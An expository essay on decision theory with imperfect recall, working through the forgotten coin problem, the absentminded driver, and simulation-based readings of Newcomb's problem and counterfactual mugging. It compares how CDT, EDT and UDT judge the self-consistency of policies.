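The agent sees a fair coin land. If it stops, it earns 2 on heads and 0 on tails. If it goes on, it forgets how the coin landed and has to guess, earning 3 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

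| On heads | On tails | Guess | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Go on | Tails | 2.5 |
| Go on | Go on | Either | 1.5 |
| Go on | Stop | Heads | 1.5 |
| Stop | Stop | None | 1 |

Under the best policy, the agent has to guess only after tails, so it can infer the result it has forgotten.

Suppose the agent has adopted this policy and sees heads. Stopping gives it a payoff of 2, but if it could fix all its remaining decisions now, it would prefer to go on and guess heads, for a payoff of 3. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if the agent never wants to change its remaining decisions in this way, so the best policy here is not time consistent.

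Whether the agent can get the 3 depends on whether it still has its new plan when it guesses. If it does, the plan works as a memory, so the agent can guess heads after heads and tails after tails and earn 3 every time. If it has only its old policy when it guesses, going on after heads earns it nothing, because it infers that the coin landed tails, since the old policy would have had it stop after heads. In that case, an agent that always gave in to the temptation would average 1.5 instead of 2.5.

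Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that a complete model must specify when the agent can make decisions and how far it can use what it knows now to influence a later choice. They add that if the agent knows it may revise its plan again, it is naive to expect such a commitment to hold.

The agent gains nothing by deviating from its policy at a single decision. On heads, stopping gives 2, while going on gives 0 because its policy is to guess tails. On tails, going on gives 3 and stopping gives 0. When it has to guess, it is certain that the coin landed tails, so it guesses tails. CDT, EDT and UDT agree on all three decisions. The temptation to deviate on heads therefore doesn't come from any of these theories, and arises only if the agent evaluates a whole new plan that it cannot carry out.

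But the policy of going on after heads, stopping after tails and guessing heads also passes the one-time test, though it is worth only 1.5. Under this policy, going on after heads is worth 3 and stopping is worth 2, while both actions are worth 0 after tails. When the agent guesses, it is certain of heads. It therefore has no reason to change its policy under CDT or EDT, although UDT would have it choose the policy worth 2.5.

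### What absentmindedness adds

When an agent can reach the same information set twice in one run, changing its action now differs from changing it at every visit. The wiki entry *absentminded driver* says that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because his memory is limited, with no outside predictor involved. This case best fits Christiano's suggestion. The driver's present choice is evidence about what he does at the other intersection but does not cause it, so CDT and EDT evaluate the choice differently.

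A causal thirder and an evidential halver arrive at the same policy, p = 2/3. Yet Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, finds that all four pairings of CDT or EDT with thirding or halving have different solutions. These two differ because 2/3 is the single best choice for an evidential halver, while a causal thirder who expects to use 2/3 at the other intersection finds every probability equally good at this one and so has no reason to change.

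Schwarz notes that a causal thirder can also remain undecided, as long as he expects, on average, to continue with probability 2/3. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 1/3 chance that he will exit at every intersection and a 2/3 chance that he will always continue. By the thirding rule, he is at the first intersection with probability 0.6. Exiting now is worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Continuing now gets him home only if he is at the first intersection and will exit at the second, which has probability 0.2. Otherwise he ends up at the motel, so continuing is worth 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8, which is also 1.6.

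The calculation gives him no reason to prefer either action. But if he acts on these odds, he ends up in the disastrous area one time in three and at the motel otherwise. His average payoff is 2/3, half that of the best policy. The one-time test does not detect this loss because it evaluates one decision at a time, and the loss comes from always doing the same thing at both intersections.

Schwarz thinks the frozen-belief test only partly applies EDT, because Piccione and Rubinstein let the driver's present choice determine his next choice but not his belief about where he is.

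### Reasons to keep to the policy

The best policy passes the one-time test, but some worse policies do too, so an agent needs another reason to prefer the best one. The obvious reason is its higher ex ante value, though it is open to question whether an agent in the middle of a run should still care about that.

In the forgotten coin problem, a policy worth 1.5 and a policy worth 2.5 are both self-consistent. On seeing heads, however, an agent with the worse policy expects 3, while an agent with the better policy expects only 2. A commentator on Taylor's proof that optimal policies are self-consistent noticed that such cases are possible, and suggested that the disagreement about them comes down to counterfactual mugging. In both problems, the better policy makes the agent worse off after one result of a coin toss, but better off by a larger amount after the other.

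With the forgotten coin, however, a forgetful agent that has the best policy stays with it even under CDT, because it can get the extra payoff only by changing its later guess as well, and by then it will have forgotten why. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails can save $100 by a single act, so a CDT agent that is sure its situation is real stays with the best policy only if something binds it to that policy.

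One argument for policy-level reasoning is stability. An agent that judges everything by ex ante value has no reason to rewrite its own decision procedure or avoid information. An agent that first updates on what it sees may have reason to do both. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, it would pay up to $4,950 to answer the request without seeing the coin, because it knows that it would refuse after seeing tails. The same commentator added that policy-level reasoning is simpler and works for agents that cannot randomise, such as the driver without dice, who has a best plan but no self-consistent plan.

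Some game theorists build this view into their definitions. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass find that a standard equilibrium concept gives arguably inappropriate results when applied unchanged to forgetful players. In their own version, players commit to their strategies before the game starts.

Tewolde and colleagues argue that the right perspective depends on the kind of agent. A person may care about what an action does for them from now on, so it may suit them to judge it from the present moment. They say an AI system or a team should judge an action by its effect on the ex ante value, even though forgetting limits how much of its behaviour it can change at any moment. Their claim about AI systems is persuasive for a designer, who chooses a policy for all the situations the system may meet, but less so as an account of what a system with its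 own goals has reason to do after it has seen the coin.

### The case for choosing locally

On the local view, a theory of rational choice only has to specify what an agent should do now, given its present beliefs. If the agent's choices at different moments do not together form the best plan, that may be regrettable without being irrational.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses the opposing principle that an agent's single acts should combine into an optimal plan. He writes that we can expect this principle to fail if the agent's preferences at different moments are not aligned, as with two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He adds that it becomes problematic when beliefs change in odd ways, giving the absentminded driver as an example. The driver learns nothing new about the road on reaching an intersection, yet he becomes unsure of where he is.

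A related principle is that if it is rational to choose a plan, it must also be rational to carry it out. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz grants that this is intuitive but notes that some forms of CDT violate it, even in simple problems where the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between choices.

Defenders of the local view can also question the argument from stability. An agent that would pay to avoid seeing the coin knows that its later self will act on different grounds. That gives it a reason to bind its later self, as people do when they lock away their savings, but it does not show that the later self would be wrong to refuse the $100. Calling the refusal wrong because it lowers the ex ante value assumes the conclusion. The commentator who listed the arguments for UDT wanted to avoid this circular reasoning.

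These objections are strongest where a chance event separates the runs. If an agent has seen heads, the payoff after tails belongs to a run that did not happen, and a local reasoner may ask why it should matter now. The driver's two decisions, however, can occur on the same trip, and a rule that does badly over his trips does so because his decisions within a single trip combine badly. He can therefore care only about the trip he is on and still regret choosing at each intersection without considering the other. So one can reject UDT in counterfactual mugging and still hold, as Rabinowicz does in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, that the driver has no real reason to abandon his plan.

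### A predictor as a forgotten simulation

The predictor in Newcomb's problem might run a copy of the agent and watch what it does. If the agent cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original, and the original has no record of what the copy did, both decisions belong to one information set. Newcomb's problem is then a case of imperfect recall, like the driver's problem and the tests of AI systems in simulation that Tewolde and colleagues study.

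Cooper and colleagues start from an agent that thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1 million there. If it is the real agent, leaving the clear box costs it $1,000. Under CDT, taking only the opaque box is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 - 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So a CDT agent takes one box, without treating its choice as evidence about anything it does not cause. It makes this decision twice in each run, so the expected gain of $499,500 per decision adds up to $999,000, which is how much more the policy of taking one box earns than the policy of taking both.

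The numbers also match when the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time and simulates the agent only after tails. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both $251,000. A causal thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and so prefers one box by about $332,667. The agent makes an average of 1.5 decisions per run, and multiplying by 1.5 gives $499,000, the difference between the two policies.

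The value learners that Bell and colleagues studied do not reach this policy, because they learn only from the rewards of their real choices. Their estimates therefore leave out any effect the learners might have as simulations.

### Doubting what one sees

AI alignment researcher Abram Demski used the same idea to argue against a view he had defended, that CDT and EDT are equivalent if the decision problem is represented carefully enough using a Bayes net, a diagram of which variables depend on which. He had blamed the cases where the two did badly on a lack of updateless reasoning, which he regarded as a separate problem. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he argued that the two problems cannot be separated, and that decisions are better represented as Taylor did, with an agent that responds to its current observation and has no memory.

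His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box holds $100. The predictor simulates the agent facing a large box that holds $1,000. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent faces the same two full boxes. Otherwise, the real agent finds the large box empty. The agent now sees two full boxes and has to choose.

The Bayes nets that Demski had been using make it impossible, in Demski's words, "to update on something and still have rational doubt in it", so an agent that observes a full box must be certain that the box is full. Taking both boxes then seems to add $100 at no cost. But with a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes never actually faces two full ones, so it never sees what follows from taking them and cannot learn from experience that doing so is a mistake.

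An agent with no memory can have this doubt, because the simulation looks the same to it as reality. Suppose its policy is to take only the large box. It then considers itself equally likely to be in the simulation or in reality. Taking both boxes would gain $100 in reality. In the simulation, taking both would leave the real agent with $100 instead of $1,000, a loss of $900. Switching therefore loses $400 on average, so the agent keeps to its policy.

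If the agent's policy is to take both boxes, only the simulated agent sees two full boxes. An agent that sees them can therefore be certain that it is in the simulation, where taking one box would raise the real agent's payoff from $100 to $1,100. So taking both boxes is not self-consistent. A CDT agent with thirding beliefs makes the same choice as a UDT agent, even though the CDT agent updates on everything it sees.

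Counterfactual mugging works in the same way if the predictor predicts by simulating the agent seeing tails. An agent that sees tails may be the simulation, in a run where the coin really landed heads. It thinks the two cases are equally likely, so paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 - 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The agent pays because it is not sure that the coin landed tails. This explains how an agent that updates can make the updateless choice, but it does not convince someone who is certain that no simulation is involved.

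Demski's title is too strong, as Wei Dai, who originally proposed UDT, showed in the comments. In his example, a driver earns 1 for leaving at the first intersection, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. A causal thirder whose policy is always to exit will keep that policy, while an evidential halver will switch to continuing.

Wei Dai therefore ranked evidential halving above causal thirding. He ranked UDT above both, because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once can also coordinate decisions made after different observations. Demski accepted the correction. He no longer endorses the post's direction, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

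One of these concerns how an agent can learn about choices it never makes, since it seems to have no data about them. Demski pointed out that it can simulate itself after observations it has not had, record what it would do, and compare this with what happens in the real world. In the example with transparent boxes, it would notice that the large box is never full on the rounds when it would have taken both. He did not manage to turn this into a working algorithm.

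### When a prediction can count as a simulation

Many predictors do not run a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this might not matter, because whether an agent should think it might be a particular thing could depend only on how that thing behaves. They then ask when a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about its location can accept the policy with the highest ex ante value.

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora, in which each twin either cooperates or testifies against the other. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug that makes her forget the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea earns 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

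F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² - (4/3)p³

This would happen if, on each occasion, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder would assign probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

Under CDT, three policies are then self-consistent: Dorothea never cooperates, cooperates about 36 per cent of the time, or cooperates about 88 per cent of the time. Their ex ante values are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. The third value is the highest that any policy achieves, and the second is the lowest. As with ordinary forgetting, the right beliefs make the best policy self-consistent, but they also leave worse policies self-consistent.

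Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists if and only if the other party's behaviour can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities without negative coefficients. This condition fails if the other party cooperates with probability 4p(1 - p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. At p = 0 this probability is 0, so the other party must never cooperate when all its simulations defect. At p = 1/2 it is 1, so the other party must always cooperate. But when p = 1/2, any finite number of simulations will sometimes all defect, so no model can meet both requirements.

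If the dependence is continuous but does not fit this form, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. As the approximations improve, some sequence of policies, each self-consistent for its approximation, converges to the set of optimal policies.

If the dependence is also differentiable everywhere, the agent doesn't need simulations. Cooper and colleagues define a rule called generalised generalised thirding, which counts expected visits as before but weights each one according to how the party acting there responds to a small change in the agent's policy. Under this rule, a policy is self-consistent for a CDT agent exactly when no small shift towards any action raises its ex ante value, so every optimal policy is self-consistent.

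In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No polynomial matches this function. One set of weights that the rule allows gives Dorothea a probability of 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is herself. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance that both of Theodora's choices are to cooperate by 0.2, and this outcome is worth an extra 3 to Dorothea. The expected gain is

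5/6 × 0.2 × 3 - 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

So she cooperates, which is also the best policy in advance.

These beliefs have to cover possibilities that the agent's observations rule out. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can tell from her own shoes that she is not Theodora. A CDT agent that uses this information may be unable to accept the best policy, for much the same reason that Conitzer's Beauty loses money in the white and black rooms.

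The approach fails for some problems in which the other party's behaviour changes abruptly, for instance because it reacts very differently to a tiny chance of defection than to none. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with a single optimal policy that a CDT agent would not accept under any reasonable rule for assigning beliefs. They count a rule as reasonable if it gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to situations that cannot occur. They also show that the parties must randomise independently each time they act.

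If a predictor actually runs the agent, the agent's belief that it may be the simulation is ordinary uncertainty about its location, like the driver's. Such a belief is much harder to justify when Theodora only resembles Dorothea. Dorothea's probability of 5/6 then comes from the slope of a function and a choice of weights, and infinitely many other weights would also work. It is not based on evidence that she might be her sister, so it gives a causal theorist who is sure that she is Dorothea no reason to change her mind.

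A causal theorist may also reject the approach's standard, ex ante value, because Cooper and colleagues calculate it by treating the agent's policy as evidence about what others do, as EDT would. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box according to the agent's genes. After the agent is born, committing to take one box can't influence the prediction, so a causal theorist who plans ahead would still plan to take both.
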